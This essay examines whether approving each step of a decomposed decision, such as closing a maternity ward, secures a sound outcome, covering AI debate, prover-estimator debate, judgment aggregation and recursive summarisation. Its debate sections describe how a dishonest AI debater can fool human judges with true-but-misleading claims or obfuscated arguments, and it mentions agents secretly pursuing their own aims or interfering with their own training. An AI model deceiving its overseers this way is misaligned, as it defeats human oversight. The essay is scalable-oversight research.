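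When errors have shared causes, an argument that needs every step to be right is less likely to fail, but several pieces of evidence for the same conclusion give less support together than they would if their errors were independent. A director who knows only how trustworthy each report is therefore can't tell how strongly five of them together support a conclusion.

#### Combining correct safety research

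AI developers may soon depend on much larger bodies of evidence. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a May 2026 paper by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, considers a plan in which AI agents do most of the research needed to show that the next generation of agents is safe. People, and later the agents themselves, combine the results into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely it is that the new agent is not secretly pursuing its own aims. The paper argues that this assessment could be disastrously overconfident even if no agent sabotages the work and every piece of research is correct within its stated uncertainty.

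Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the new agent is safe. Someone who treats the ten as independent will conclude that the risk is low. But all ten may assume the same theory of why AI agents behave as they do, in which case the real risk is much higher. They list three sources of such dependence. Agents with the same weights and training tend to make the same mistakes, human reviewers have biases in common, and research groups share methods and concepts.

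Comparing papers two at a time can miss a link between their errors. Suppose three papers, A, B and C, each have a 50% chance of being wrong. A and B err independently, and C is wrong only when exactly one of them is. The errors of any two papers look unrelated, yet there is a 75% chance that at least two of the three are wrong, compared with 50% if all three were independent. The links can also change suddenly. If a new agent learned to interfere with its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would become wrong at the same time.

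The researchers could base the assessment on a few key papers, which would have simpler links, but they would then have to trust whoever chose the papers. Bowkis and colleagues think methods from other kinds of safety engineering may help, such as networks that map which pieces of evidence depend on which. They don't think existing schemes for dividing up a judgement solve the problem, because most assume that the parts are easy to put back together.

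This argument includes no measurement of how closely the errors in AI-written papers are linked, but the arithmetic of the five reports shows that even weak links can matter. The history of science also contains cases like the ten papers. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, and physicists gave up the idea only after the Michelson-Morley experiment in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues point out that science usually corrects such errors by trying again, whereas a developer that releases a dangerous system may not get another try.

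Looking again protects reviewers less than it seems to if the first look influences the second. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, found that people became more confident in an AI system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. The researchers tested only simple forms of oversight and caution that their results reveal little about more elaborate ones.

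### Letting two systems argue

If a person can't check every step, a second AI system might find the bad one. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems by debate. One system defends an answer and another attacks it. They divide the answer into smaller claims, pick one they disagree about, divide that, and continue until they reach a claim simple enough for a person to judge. The person's verdict on that claim decides which system wins.

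*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* illustrates the appeal of debate with Robert Moses, who held no elected office but drafted laws for New York State. Legislators voted for the laws without noticing that a few phrases gave him enormous power. An opponent who knew the law as well as Moses could have pointed to those phrases, and the legislators would have had only a few lines to read.

The authority at Westbrook has only one system, which answers questions about its own advice, an arrangement researchers call consultancy. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, human and AI judges in experiments were less accurate with a consultant than with two debaters when the researchers made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. The human judges made many of their errors because the consultant obscured the evidence that mattered.

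#### When every claim is true and the impression is false

When Barnes and Christiano tried debate with people (*Debate update*, 2020), some dishonest debaters made arguments in which every claim was correct but the claims together were misleading. The honest debater had to choose one claim to contest, but none of them was wrong.

In an invented case from Westbrook, the system might output three statements: Eastgate has three times as many consultants as Westbrook, Westbrook transferred eleven women to Eastgate last year, and births at Westbrook have fallen. All three could be true and still lead most readers to conclude wrongly that Westbrook is less safe. Perhaps Westbrook transfers women early, before they are in danger, and has better results than Eastgate for the births it handles itself.

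Barnes and Christiano dealt with this by adding a question to every round about which answer is better, given that round's questions and answers. If the claims don't support the dishonest answer, the honest debater can choose to argue about the inference from the claims to the answer. Critics in Ought's film-review study had no such option, which is partly why missing evidence got past the judges. Writing down the extra question alone would invite Carroll's regress, but here an opponent has a reason to explain what is wrong with the inference. The remedy still depends on a debater who notices the problem and a judge who can follow the explanation.

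### Flaws that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano found no remedy for another kind of bad argument. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, so they know that the argument has a flaw. But the argument is long, the flaw is in only one or two places, and neither debater knows where. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that someone made by multiplying two large primes. A computer can quickly show that such a number is not prime without finding its factors. For example, if p is a prime larger than 2, then 2^(p−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. But 2^14 is 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 15, so 15 is not prime. This calculation doesn't reveal the factors 3 and 5. Better tests work on enormous numbers, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer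 to factor a number like RSA-2048.

Suppose the debaters are asked whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors besides itself. The honest debater says yes, and gives the result of a test with a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater says no, picks some number X, and makes two claims:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor larger than X.

The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false, but it can't say which without knowing something about where the factors are. If the debaters halve the range in which the smaller factor could lie, and keep halving each part, then after ten rounds there are 1,024 claims and 1,023 of them are true. Someone who picked 100 of these at random would miss the false one about nine times in ten. Each claim would still cover far too many possible factors for a person to check.

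The dishonest debater can also copy the honest one's complaint and say there is a mistake somewhere in the proof about the test, but it can't tell where. The judge then sees two arguments and two vague objections. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is right, but so is almost every step in the dishonest one.

#### Icebergs, trains and a ball on a string

Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat a debate, because a search through all possible factors looks so unlike a short proof. They were more worried by debates about physics problems, including ones about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. The judges were paid participants who had passed a test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easy physics question wrong. As far as the researchers could tell, a debater could build an argument with a hidden flaw for the wrong answer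 to every physics problem they studied. Finding the flaw seemed to require looking at every claim.

Judges couldn't identify the dishonest arguments by their length, because honest ones were long too. Two honest arguments had about 30 claims each when less than half of each argument had been written out. At the bottom of the arguments, the debaters disagreed at most about whether a claim was nearly certain or 96% likely. A debater who knows that one of 30 claims is false, but not which one, can call each about 97% likely, so a judge has to notice very small differences in confidence. Barnes and Christiano say that judges often needed to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater, which is probably too much to ask.

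The evidence is limited. One team chose the problems and the debaters, and a reader who asked whether other experts could find the flaws was told that nobody had tested this systematically. But the problem arises even if only some false arguments hide their flaws this well, as long as judges can't tell which ones do.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can support an argument only if the argument is small enough for random checks to find a single flaw, or robust enough to remain correct unless it has many flaws. They believe many important decisions have no argument of either kind.

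### Experts who can't show every step

Someone can have good reasons for a conclusion without being able to produce a checkable argument for it. Barnes and Christiano think experts are often justified in being 90% confident of an answer even when they couldn't, in any reasonable time, write out a case that a layperson could check step by step. Experts have concepts that shorten their reasoning, and they trust those concepts partly because of long experience. After doing hundreds of similar problems, a physicist may know that one way of setting up a problem will get messy and another won't, but have little more to say about it.

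An experienced midwife might similarly be right that Eastgate's labour ward will become unsafe at a certain level of crowding. To convince the director through forty small questions, the midwife would have to replace years of experience with statistics on staffing, delays and emergencies. Each substitution would add a step that could be wrong, and a clever opponent could cast doubt on many of these steps, which might lead the director to reject good advice.

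The substitution also affects premise 3, that the decision rests on the steps shown. Even an honest debater may have to offer an argument that differs from its own reasons, because the judge couldn't follow those reasons.

### Asking the opponent for probabilities

For five years the best reply to the hidden-flaw problem was to stop dividing the argument during the debate. Instead, one debater would write out every step and the other would point to a bad one. This works if the opponent can check each step, but the full argument may be far too long to write. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to keep dividing the argument, in which the opponent only has to estimate how likely the flaw is to be in each part, rather than find it.

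They call the debaters the prover and the estimator, and the debate runs as follows:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right, and divides the question into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how their answers go together.
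4. The rules compare the estimator's first probability with what its new ones imply. The prover gains points if there is a gap in the direction it predicted, and loses them if the gap is in the other direction.
5. The prover picks a subclaim, and the debate continues with that. In the last round a person judges the claim that is left, and the prover scores according to whether it predicted which way the estimator was wrong.

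Suppose the prover defends a false answer with ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can identify which. The estimator can assign a probability of 0% to the answer being right, 100% to exactly one subclaim being false, and 90% to each subclaim being true. These probabilities are consistent, so the prover gains nothing from comparing them and has to pick a subclaim and bet that 90% is too low or too high. If it bets on too low, it gains 0.1 of a point nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten. On average it gains nothing, so hiding the flaw doesn't help it.

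#### What the method guarantees

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win against any estimator, provided it can answer all the subclaims correctly and its argument is stable, a condition explained below. They also prove that for every dishonest prover, there is an estimator that holds its average reward to almost nothing without using vastly more computing power than the prover. Points are worth more in later rounds, so an honest prover that eventually catches the estimator in a mistake makes up for any earlier losses.

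These guarantees have limits. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but the procedure for constructing one requires knowing the true answers, so developers would have to hope that training finds one. The computation an estimator needs grows so fast with the number of subclaims that each question can have only a few. The two debaters also need similar abilities, since a much stronger prover could hide things from the estimator. Finally, the guarantees hold on average over many questions, so they are more useful for training an AI system than for deciding about one maternity ward.

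The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who later joined as authors, found the error and corrected it in a version dated July 2026. Experts had written and discussed the original proof for months, which shows how easily a long argument can go wrong in one place.

#### Arguments that survive a few mistakes

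An argument is stable if a small chance of error in each answer to its subclaims creates only a small chance that its conclusion changes. More exactly, suppose each answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, and the errors may be correlated in any way. The argument is ρ-stable if the probability that its conclusion changes is never more than ρ × ε, so a lower ρ means a more robust argument.

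Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a conclusion that depends on what a majority of scientific studies show. Suppose there are 99 studies of a drug, and someone claims that a certain number of them support it. If the conclusion is false, how likely is a person to find out by checking, at random, one of the studies said to support the drug?

| What the conclusion needs | Studies said to support it | Fewest errors that would reverse it | Chance that one check finds an error | ρ |
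|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 99 studies | 99 | 1 | at least 1 in 99 | 99 |
| A majority | 50 | 1 | at least 1 in 50 | 50 |
| A majority | 66 | 17 | at least 17 in 66 | about 3.9 |

In the last row, a liar needs at least 17 false claims among the 66, so checking one claim at random has about a 26% chance of finding a false one. A proof is like the first row because every step must be correct. The prover-estimator method can't distinguish a true argument that needs every step from a false one with a hidden flaw, so it rejects both. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety. They also hope that debaters could use a proof checker such as Lean for mathematical claims and reserve debate for questions where evidence accumulates.

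Under this definition of stability, ρ is 1 for the five reports on Eastgate, because the conclusion fails only if all five are wrong. If each report is 10% likely to be wrong, the conclusion is at most 10% likely to fail, however closely the reports are linked. To lower that limit to one in 100,000, someone has to establish that the reports are independent. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, note that a stable argument is always possible when there is enough independent evidence. They leave open how often such evidence exists and whether a human judge can recognise it, which is close to the difficulty that Bowkis and colleagues later described.

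Elizabeth Barnes was impressed by the proofs but didn't think they should much change anyone's view of whether hidden flaws are a problem. A judge can avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might hide a flaw, so she had always understood the problem as one about honest arguments. Stability excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, and she thought the new method didn't solve her original examples. But she accepted that the honest debaters in the physics experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. Barnes seems right about the conjunctive arguments, and most plans are partly conjunctive. For example, Westbrook should close only if Eastgate is safe and women can reach it, and no amount of evidence that one condition holds makes up for the other failing.

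### Results since the correction

In October 2026 the three researchers who had corrected the proof, together with Jonah Brown-Cohen, published a simpler method with stronger guarantees in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). The method starts with a rule, agreed in advance, for combining the answers to subclaims. The first debater divides the question and answers every part. The second debater checks how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those answers. If it is more sensitive than the rules allow, the first debater loses at once. Otherwise the second debater picks a subclaim at random, with higher odds for those that matter more, and the debate moves to it.

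The opponent never needs to know which answer is false. If the first debater is lying, each round has a probability of at least 1/ρ of carrying the lie into the next, so a debate with d rounds catches it with a probability of at least 1/ρ^d. A tree three levels deep with 99 subclaims per question has 970,299 claims at the bottom. If 66 of the 99 subclaims support a majority conclusion at each level, one debate catches a lie with a probability of at least (17/66)^3, or 1.7%, and 174 debates would catch it with a probability of 95%. If each conclusion needed all 99 of its subclaims, so few debates would not reliably catch a lie.

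The new guarantee holds for each individual question, and each debater does best by being honest, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do substantially better in the same setting. Any method that uses people only to answer questions needs around ρ^d answers. To get past this limit, a method would have to use information about how human judgement works internally, and Li and colleagues find it implausible that the known mathematical techniques for this could apply to people. The sensitivity of an argument therefore seems to be an obstacle that better rules for debate won't remove.

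Nobody has yet shown that AI systems learn to debate this way. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models (1 to 8 billion parameters) in prover-estimator debate about long reading passages. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% and the prover barely changed. In one debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator put everything near 50%. Guan and Hou suspect a deeper mismatch between what the rules reward and what training can teach, but they say their results don't refute the theory. The experiment is poor evidence about much stronger systems because the models were weak, the debates were shallow, and it included no test of hidden flaws.

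*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer with a working method could argue that an AI research agent trained by debate is honest nearly all the time. The system would give no answer when it had no stable argument for one, which is safe but not much use if it happens often. The outline covers only settings where a few bad decisions can do only a little harm, and only questions without value judgements. Closing a ward fails both conditions, because it is one large decision that the authority can't easily reverse, and it depends on how much risk people should accept to save money.

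### A verdict on one narrow claim

All of these methods are meant to give people, or the training process, good reason to trust an answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a debate about a complicated pull request in which the dispute narrows to the version of one software library. A person can then decide the debate by checking the version, without having to read or understand the rest of the code. The method is designed to allow this, which is a great advantage for training.

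Even after a perfect debate about Westbrook, the director might have looked up only the time of one ambulance journey. A long record of such debates could give the director better grounds for trusting the advice than forty approvals would, but it wouldn't help the director say whether twelve extra midwives were a reason to keep the ward open.

Li and colleagues' method comes closest to helping, because the debaters must agree on how the answers combine, and the opponent works out which sets of errors would reverse the conclusion. A director who saw these sets would know whether the advice followed the staffing rule or the savings rule. But the opponent can do the calculation and win the debate without showing anyone the sets.

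## How each step can be acceptable and the outcome not

Even if every fact in the Westbrook case is correct, Premise 2, that the whole is right if every step is right, could still fail. The reviewers also approve value judgements, such as that Eastgate is safe enough or that a saving is worth a longer journey, and people can accept each of these judgements and still object to the result.

### Three reviewers and two premises

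Suppose the authority will close Westbrook only if Eastgate is safe enough and nobody can find the staff for two wards. A midwife, a recruiter and a manager each consider both conditions.

| Reviewer | Is Eastgate safe enough? | Is it impossible to staff both wards? | Should Westbrook close? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midwife | No | Yes | No |
| Recruiter | Yes | No | No |
| Manager | Yes | Yes | Yes |
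| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

All three reviewers are consistent, but a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Westbrook therefore closes if the authority counts votes on the premises, but stays open if it counts votes on the closure itself.

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed this problem in courts with several judges. A defendant is liable for breach of contract only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. Two of three judges may accept each point even though only one accepts both. In *The One and the Many* (1993), Kornhauser and Sager suggest that judges in this position should discuss whether the case is better decided by counting votes on each point or on the final verdict, and then take a "metavote" on that question.

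In a question tree, people judge the steps, and nobody votes on the closure as a whole. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, give an example of how this can go wrong. Three workers must decide whether to give up a pay rise to pay for a guard against electrocution. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different premise, so all three oppose the sacrifice, but every premise passes by two votes to one. Reviewers at Westbrook could likewise close a ward that every one of them would have kept open, and they might never find out if each saw only one question.

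Majority voting is not the only culprit. List and Pettit prove that the problem affects any method of combining people's yes-or-no judgements on two separate claims and on whether both are true. No method can do all of the following:

- accept any combination of views, provided each person's own views are complete and consistent;
- give everyone's views equal weight;
- settle every claim in the same way, looking only at people's views on that claim;
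- always produce a complete and consistent set of views for the group, including whatever those views imply.

A group therefore has to give something up. It can let one person decide, or vote on the premises and accept whatever follows. But people may disagree about which claims are the premises. For example, someone who is certain that Westbrook should stay open may conclude that Eastgate can't be safe enough, while someone else first judges whether Eastgate is safe enough and then decides whether Westbrook should stay open.

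Another option is to require a very large majority. With three claims, the group accepts a claim only if more than two-thirds of its members do. Fewer than a third then reject each accepted claim, so at least one person must accept all of them, and the accepted claims are consistent because that person's views are. For k claims, the majority has to be larger than (k − 1)/k. If forty people each judged all forty questions at Westbrook, they would have to be unanimous to accept any claim, and would probably leave many questions undecided.

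The problem remains when a group gives numbers instead of votes. In an example from *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026), three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output. Each expert's figures are consistent. The median estimates are €106,000 per worker and 26 million workers, which imply a total of €2,756 billion, but the median estimate of the total is €2,900 billion. Averaging the estimates also gives inconsistent figures. Dietrich and List point out that combining the output of several AI agents raises similar problems.

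This means that forty reviewers' approvals can't replace the director's own judgement. It doesn't refute premise 2 for a director who works through all forty steps alone, because one person can hold consistent views on all of them. A puzzle about a man and an electric current is a greater problem for premise 2 in that case, because it involves only one judge.

### Closing one ward at a time

In *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990), the philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. It has settings from 0 to 1,000. Once a week he may turn it up by one setting in return for $10,000, but he can never turn it down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so each increase seems worth the money. At 1,000 he is in so much pain that he would return all $10 million to be rid of the device.

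Suppose a region has thirteen maternity wards, and the average journey to one takes 15 minutes. Every year an official proposes closing a ward, which would add five minutes to the average journey and save £4 million a year. Five more minutes seems reasonable for that saving, and the same director approves each closure. After twelve years the region has one ward, an average journey of 75 minutes and annual savings of £48 million. Hardly anyone would have accepted those changes if the official had proposed them all at once.

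*Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence* (Budolfson, 2024) defends economists' straightforward reply against philosophers who think that every step is rational. If the early steps make the man better off and the later ones make him worse off, there must be a best place to stop, even if it is hard to find, and the step after it is a mistake. Economists reason the same way about how much pollution a society should allow.

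Suppose, using invented figures, that each ward closure saves £4 million a year and that n closures together do harm worth £n²/2 million a year. The first closure adds £0.5 million of harm. The fourth adds £3.5 million and is still worthwhile, but the fifth adds £4.5 million, so the director should refuse it. By the eighth closure the total harm equals the total savings, and by the twelfth the region is £24 million a year worse off than it was before any closures.

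If this reply is right, premise 2 still holds, because the fifth closure was a wrong step. But a director who sees only the question "Is £4 million worth another five minutes?" can't tell that the step is wrong. The answer depends on how many wards have already closed, so the question isn't self-contained.

Quinn thought the man should choose a sensible stopping point at the start and keep to it. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, objects that this doesn't explain what is wrong with someone who never makes a plan and ends up at 1,000. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman argue that the fault lies in the whole pattern of choices, and that no single choice in it has to be irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives their example of someone browsing the web instead of writing an important memo. One more second of browsing never stops the person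 from finishing the memo, but at some point they have to stop browsing. If Tenenbaum and Raffman are right, premise 2 is false, since a series of acceptable choices can be unacceptable as a whole.

White thinks their account doesn't explain how the man should use this knowledge in a particular choice. He proposes that the man should take a step only if it could have been part of a plan that was reasonable at the start, whether or not he made such a plan. The man would then compare each new setting with all the earlier ones, including 0, instead of only with last week's. On the invented figures for the wards, the closures would also stop at four under this rule. White can still accept that someone whose only options are 799 and 800 may sensibly choose 800.

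Budolfson doubts that anyone could identify the best setting in advance, and suggests continuing until you can tell you have passed it. That may be good advice for someone being paid to accept a little more discomfort, but a health authority would find out it had gone too far when more births started to go wrong, and might not be able to reopen a ward.

All of these remedies require looking beyond the latest step, and Quinn's and White's also require knowing where the series began. The argument over whether each step was rational therefore matters less to the director than it seems to. The ward closures are easier than Quinn's case in one respect, because anyone can measure five minutes and add up the total, but somebody must have the job of doing it.

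### Values in the choice of questions

Whoever divides a question can settle a matter of value before anyone answers the parts. In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, William Saunders gives the example of an AI system that has to answer "What action does the user want me to take?" It could divide this into "What are the user's values?" and "What action is best according to these values?"

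Saunders says the division "is not corrigible", even though it looks harmless. A corrigible system is, roughly, one that accepts correction from people and helps them to correct it. He objects that the division leads to an action optimised for an approximate model of the user's values, which could be wrong. The original question is about a person, who can object or change their mind, but the second sub-question is about a description of that person. Someone could answer the second sub-question perfectly without learning that the description had left something out.

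Suppose a reviewer at Westbrook confirms that residents value safety and low costs. They do, but they also want care close to home, which the answer doesn't mention. Another reviewer then looks for the best option according to the answer, using these invented scores:

| Option | Safety | Savings | Closeness | Total without closeness | Total with closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep both wards open | 7 | 0 | 8 | 7 | 15 |
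| Keep Westbrook for low-risk births | 7 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| Close Westbrook | 8 | 6 | 0 | 14 | 14 |

The second reviewer correctly picks closure, which has the highest score but is the worst of the three options once closeness, the value missing from the list, is counted. Closure does well on the listed values by giving up closeness entirely, so choosing the highest score made the omission more harmful.

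A person who saw the whole case might notice that the plan looked nothing like what residents had in mind. But Saunders believes that Christiano's approach is meant to use overseers who each see very little at a time, perhaps the equivalent of ten words of English, so that a manipulative message can't corrupt them. These overseers couldn't apply common sense to the whole task, so the designers would have to work out safe divisions beforehand. Saunders admits that "corrigibility" still needs a clearer definition. His example also doesn't show that every division has this fault. Adding the question "Would the user object to this plan?" would bring the user's wishes back into the decision, especially if someone asked the user directly.

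#### How splitting a question can give it more weight

The value judgements used to join the results of separate steps often go unstated. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) compare two replies to someone asking how to get to campus. One names two ways to travel and mentions the cost, while the other is brief and recommends a single option. Each reply meets two of the four criteria, so which is better depends on how much each criterion matters. The first reply wins by 0.70 to 0.30 if its two criteria have weights of 0.35 each and the others 0.15 each, and it loses by the same margin if the weights are swapped.

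Pan and colleagues gave six language models the results of such comparisons on five criteria. They told the models to declare no winner if each reply was better on at least one criterion, and forbade them to decide by majority. The models made no mistakes when one reply was at least as good on every criterion, but on 1,345 conflicting cases they named a winner between 9% and 81% of the time. The researchers also swapped the order of the replies. In all 577 instances where a model chose the same reply in both orders, that reply had won on more criteria, which matches the forbidden majority rule.

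Models that reasoned before answering broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgements. But when the instructions left the trade-off open and GPT-6.1-sol had to read the actual replies, it named a winner without stating the trade-off behind its choice in 29.8% of 400 conflicting cases.

If a join follows the majority of criteria, a subject with more questions has more influence on the result. The Westbrook tree has one branch on cost. If someone split it into building costs and staff costs, cost would count as two criteria instead of one. Every answer would still be true, but no reviewer would have agreed to give cost more weight.

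### The case for relying on good parts

Some researchers hope that approval of the parts will carry over to the whole. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (Mai, Kaczér and colleagues, 2025) proposes training an AI system whose complete solutions are too complex for people to judge. The system divides a task into parts, and a second model, about as capable as a person, solves and judges each one. The system then combines the parts, and a program checks whether the result is correct. The system earns a reward for a correct result and for each part that the second model approves.

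The method is attractive because it would let people keep influencing a system they could no longer check directly. People's values change, so developers would keep training the second model on new human feedback, and its new judgements would affect every part of later solutions.

But nobody judges whether a complete solution fits people's values. Mai and colleagues rely on the hypothesis that the alignment of the parts generalises to the whole, which they call the part-to-complete generalization hypothesis. They suggest that a model may learn the intention behind the approvals and respect it when combining the parts. They compare this to earlier findings that strong models trained by weaker ones keep some of the good behaviour, and that good behaviour learned on easy examples can carry over to harder ones. They also argue that loopholes would be harder to exploit if every component had to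 pass a check.

These are reasonable grounds for testing the hypothesis, but they aren't direct evidence for it. The paper is a plan for research and includes no experiment. Mai and colleagues propose testing how far the hypothesis holds on tasks where non-experts judge the parts of a job that normally requires an expert. No published test seems to have followed.

They also give a counterexample in which an AI agent has to book a restaurant that suits a group of friends. The agent has three approved parts, which ask a person for their preferences, find a restaurant that everyone likes, and book a table. A sensible plan uses them in that order. A bad plan books a table at every restaurant each person mentions, and only then looks for one they all like. Five friends with four favourites each could end up with twenty bookings. Both plans use the same approved parts, and a program that checked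 only whether the group had a table at a suitable restaurant would accept either.

To prevent this, Mai and colleagues suggest limiting how the system can combine parts, or having the second model judge a summary of the whole. They also recommend against making the parts too simple, because that moves the difficult reasoning into the combination. This complicates factored cognition, because a reviewer can judge smaller steps more reliably, but smaller steps leave more of the reasoning to be done when they are combined.

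*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that checking components separately can't guarantee that they are safe in combination. Two agents may together be able to do something forbidden that neither could do alone. For example, if one assistant can see which patient is in which bed and another can see the diagnosis for each bed, they can match names to diagnoses only by combining what they see. The proof doesn't refute Mai and colleagues, who claim only that good parts probably lead to good wholes to some extent.

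### When approval does carry over

Approving the parts is enough when one person judges them all and the value of each part doesn't depend on the others. The value of the whole is then a sum:

V = v₁ + v₂ + ... + vₙ.

If every part has a positive value, so does the whole. For example, replacing the boilers at ten clinics is worthwhile if each new boiler saves more than it costs and the authority can afford all ten.

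With two judges, each step can be acceptable and the outcome not, even though the values still add up. Suppose the midwife values one change at +1 and another at −3, while the recruiter does the reverse. If each judges only the change they like, both changes pass, although both people think the pair is worth −2. Mai and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the model judging the parts applies consistent values to all of them.

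Even a single judge can approve steps that are each acceptable but together cross a threshold. Suppose an ambulance journey is safe up to 45 minutes and currently takes 35, and the authority is considering four changes that would each add five minutes. Compared with today's journey, each change alone gives a safe 40 minutes, but all four together give 55, which is over the limit.

The Westbrook closure meets none of these conditions, because its branches affect one another, journey times can cross a safety threshold, and forty people judge the steps. The authority could improve each step by stating which trade-off it assumes, what else is changing and which starting point to use for comparison. Reviewers would then have a better basis for approving a step, but each would have to understand much of the whole decision.

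## Summaries that bring the steps back to one person

The authority could also use its tree to write an account of the decision that one person can read and keep in mind. Reviewers would still handle small parts, but someone would summarise these, then summarise the summaries, until the case for closing Westbrook fitted on a page. This is probably the most promising way to get from understanding the steps to understanding the whole decision. Researchers have tried it on novels and films, where a person who knows the whole work can check what the summary left out.

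### Summarising novels the judges hadn't read

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, to summarise whole books. GPT-3 could take in about 1,500 words at once, and the books they trained it on, mostly novels, averaged more than 100,000. They therefore used a tree:

1. A simple program cuts the book into passages, and the model summarises each one. It also sees as many of the earlier summaries as will fit, so that it has some idea of the story so far.
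2. The program puts ten or so neighbouring summaries together, and the model summarises those.
3. The process repeats until one summary covers the whole book.

Each round shortens the text by a factor of five to ten. At ten to one, 100,000 words become 10,000, then 1,000, then 100.

People trained the model by writing sample summaries and choosing the better of two summaries the model had written. They judged each summary only against the text directly below it in the tree, so they could judge a summary of summaries without having read the book. Without the tree, each training example would have cost more than fifty times as much, because someone would have had to read the whole book first.

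For the final test, Wu and colleagues did pay people to read whole books, with two readers for each of 40 popular titles from 2020 that the model had never seen. The readers wrote their own summaries and rated the model's and each other's from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and more than 15% scored 5. Readers sometimes gave each other a 5 or 6 too, but on average the model's summaries were significantly worse than theirs.

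The whole-book summaries also scored lower than the summaries at any single level of the tree. Wu and colleagues weren't surprised, because every error lower down can reach the top. If each of three rounds kept 90% of what mattered, the last summary would keep about 73% of it, even though a judge could reasonably have approved every round.

#### Laura, and a hand in marriage

Many of the summaries included the important events but read like lists of them. One version of the model wrote nine summaries of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land*, and the highest-rated one goes from Obama's expectation that politics will be brutal to a woman called Laura, who has advanced breast cancer, and then to American policy in the Middle East. Laura presumably mattered in the passage where she appears, but a reader of the summary can't tell why she is mentioned.

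The model made other errors because it had too little of the book. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model had only the passage and summarised it as a marriage proposal. A judge who had only the same passage might well have approved the summary.

Wu and colleagues also describe a loss that involves no mistake. A novelist may convey growing love or resentment through small details in many chapters, none important enough to include in a chapter summary. Every summary could then be a good summary of the text it covers, and the book's main theme would still disappear. Moving the boundaries between passages also produced quite different summaries.

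#### Answering questions from a summary

If a summary gives understanding of the whole, someone who has read only the summary should be able to answer questions about the book. Wu and colleagues ran a version of this test with another language model as the reader. They gave it their summaries and a standard set of questions about books and film scripts, then scored its answers by how closely the wording matched the correct ones.

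It scored 18.5 with the single summary at the top of the tree and 21.0 with the summaries one level below. An earlier system that searched the full text had scored 32.0. The questions came from Wikipedia's plot summaries, so they should have suited a reader who knew only the outline. The comparison with the earlier system is rough, because weaker question-answering models did much worse with the same summaries, which suggests that many of the errors came from the reader. But the same reader did better with the level below the top, so the last round of summarising probably removed information it needed. This gives the director at Westbrook a reason to read the four branch summaries as well as the final page.

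### Sending the summary back down the tree

Verroios and Bernstein (2014), in *Context Trees*, had already tried to give crowdworkers a view of a whole story that none of them had time to read. Their main example was *Hard Feelings*, a short story by Barbara D'Amato, in which two police officers are accused of leaving a man to die in a burning flat. One officer says the man's forehead was cold, so he was already dead. The other says it was warm. Their superiors suspect a lie, but both officers are telling the truth. The man was dead. His forehead felt cold to the first officer, who had just touched a hot wall, and warm to the second, who had been rubbing snow on somebody whose clothes were on fire.

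A worker who saw only the paragraph about the snow could not know that it solves the mystery, so a summary written from the bottom up might leave it out. Verroios and Bernstein therefore sent the finished summary back down the tree.

Workers first summarised the scenes four at a time, and others combined those summaries three at a time. Four workers each wrote a version of every summary, and the people at the next level voted for the best one. New workers then read the summary of the whole story, followed by the summaries leading down to their own part. They described the most important event in each piece below and rated its importance from 1 to 7.

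People tend to overrate whatever they have just spent time on, so the researchers scaled the ratings to keep a scene from counting for more than its part of the story. If a part was rated 0.5 and a worker rated its three scenes 3, 3 and 6, the scaled ratings for the scenes would be 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5.

The researchers split the story into 29 pieces and a 104-minute film into 30, then used this method on both. They compared the scenes the workers chose as most important with those chosen by four experienced reviewers who had read or watched everything.

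| Method | Cost for the film | Cost for the story |
|---|---|---|
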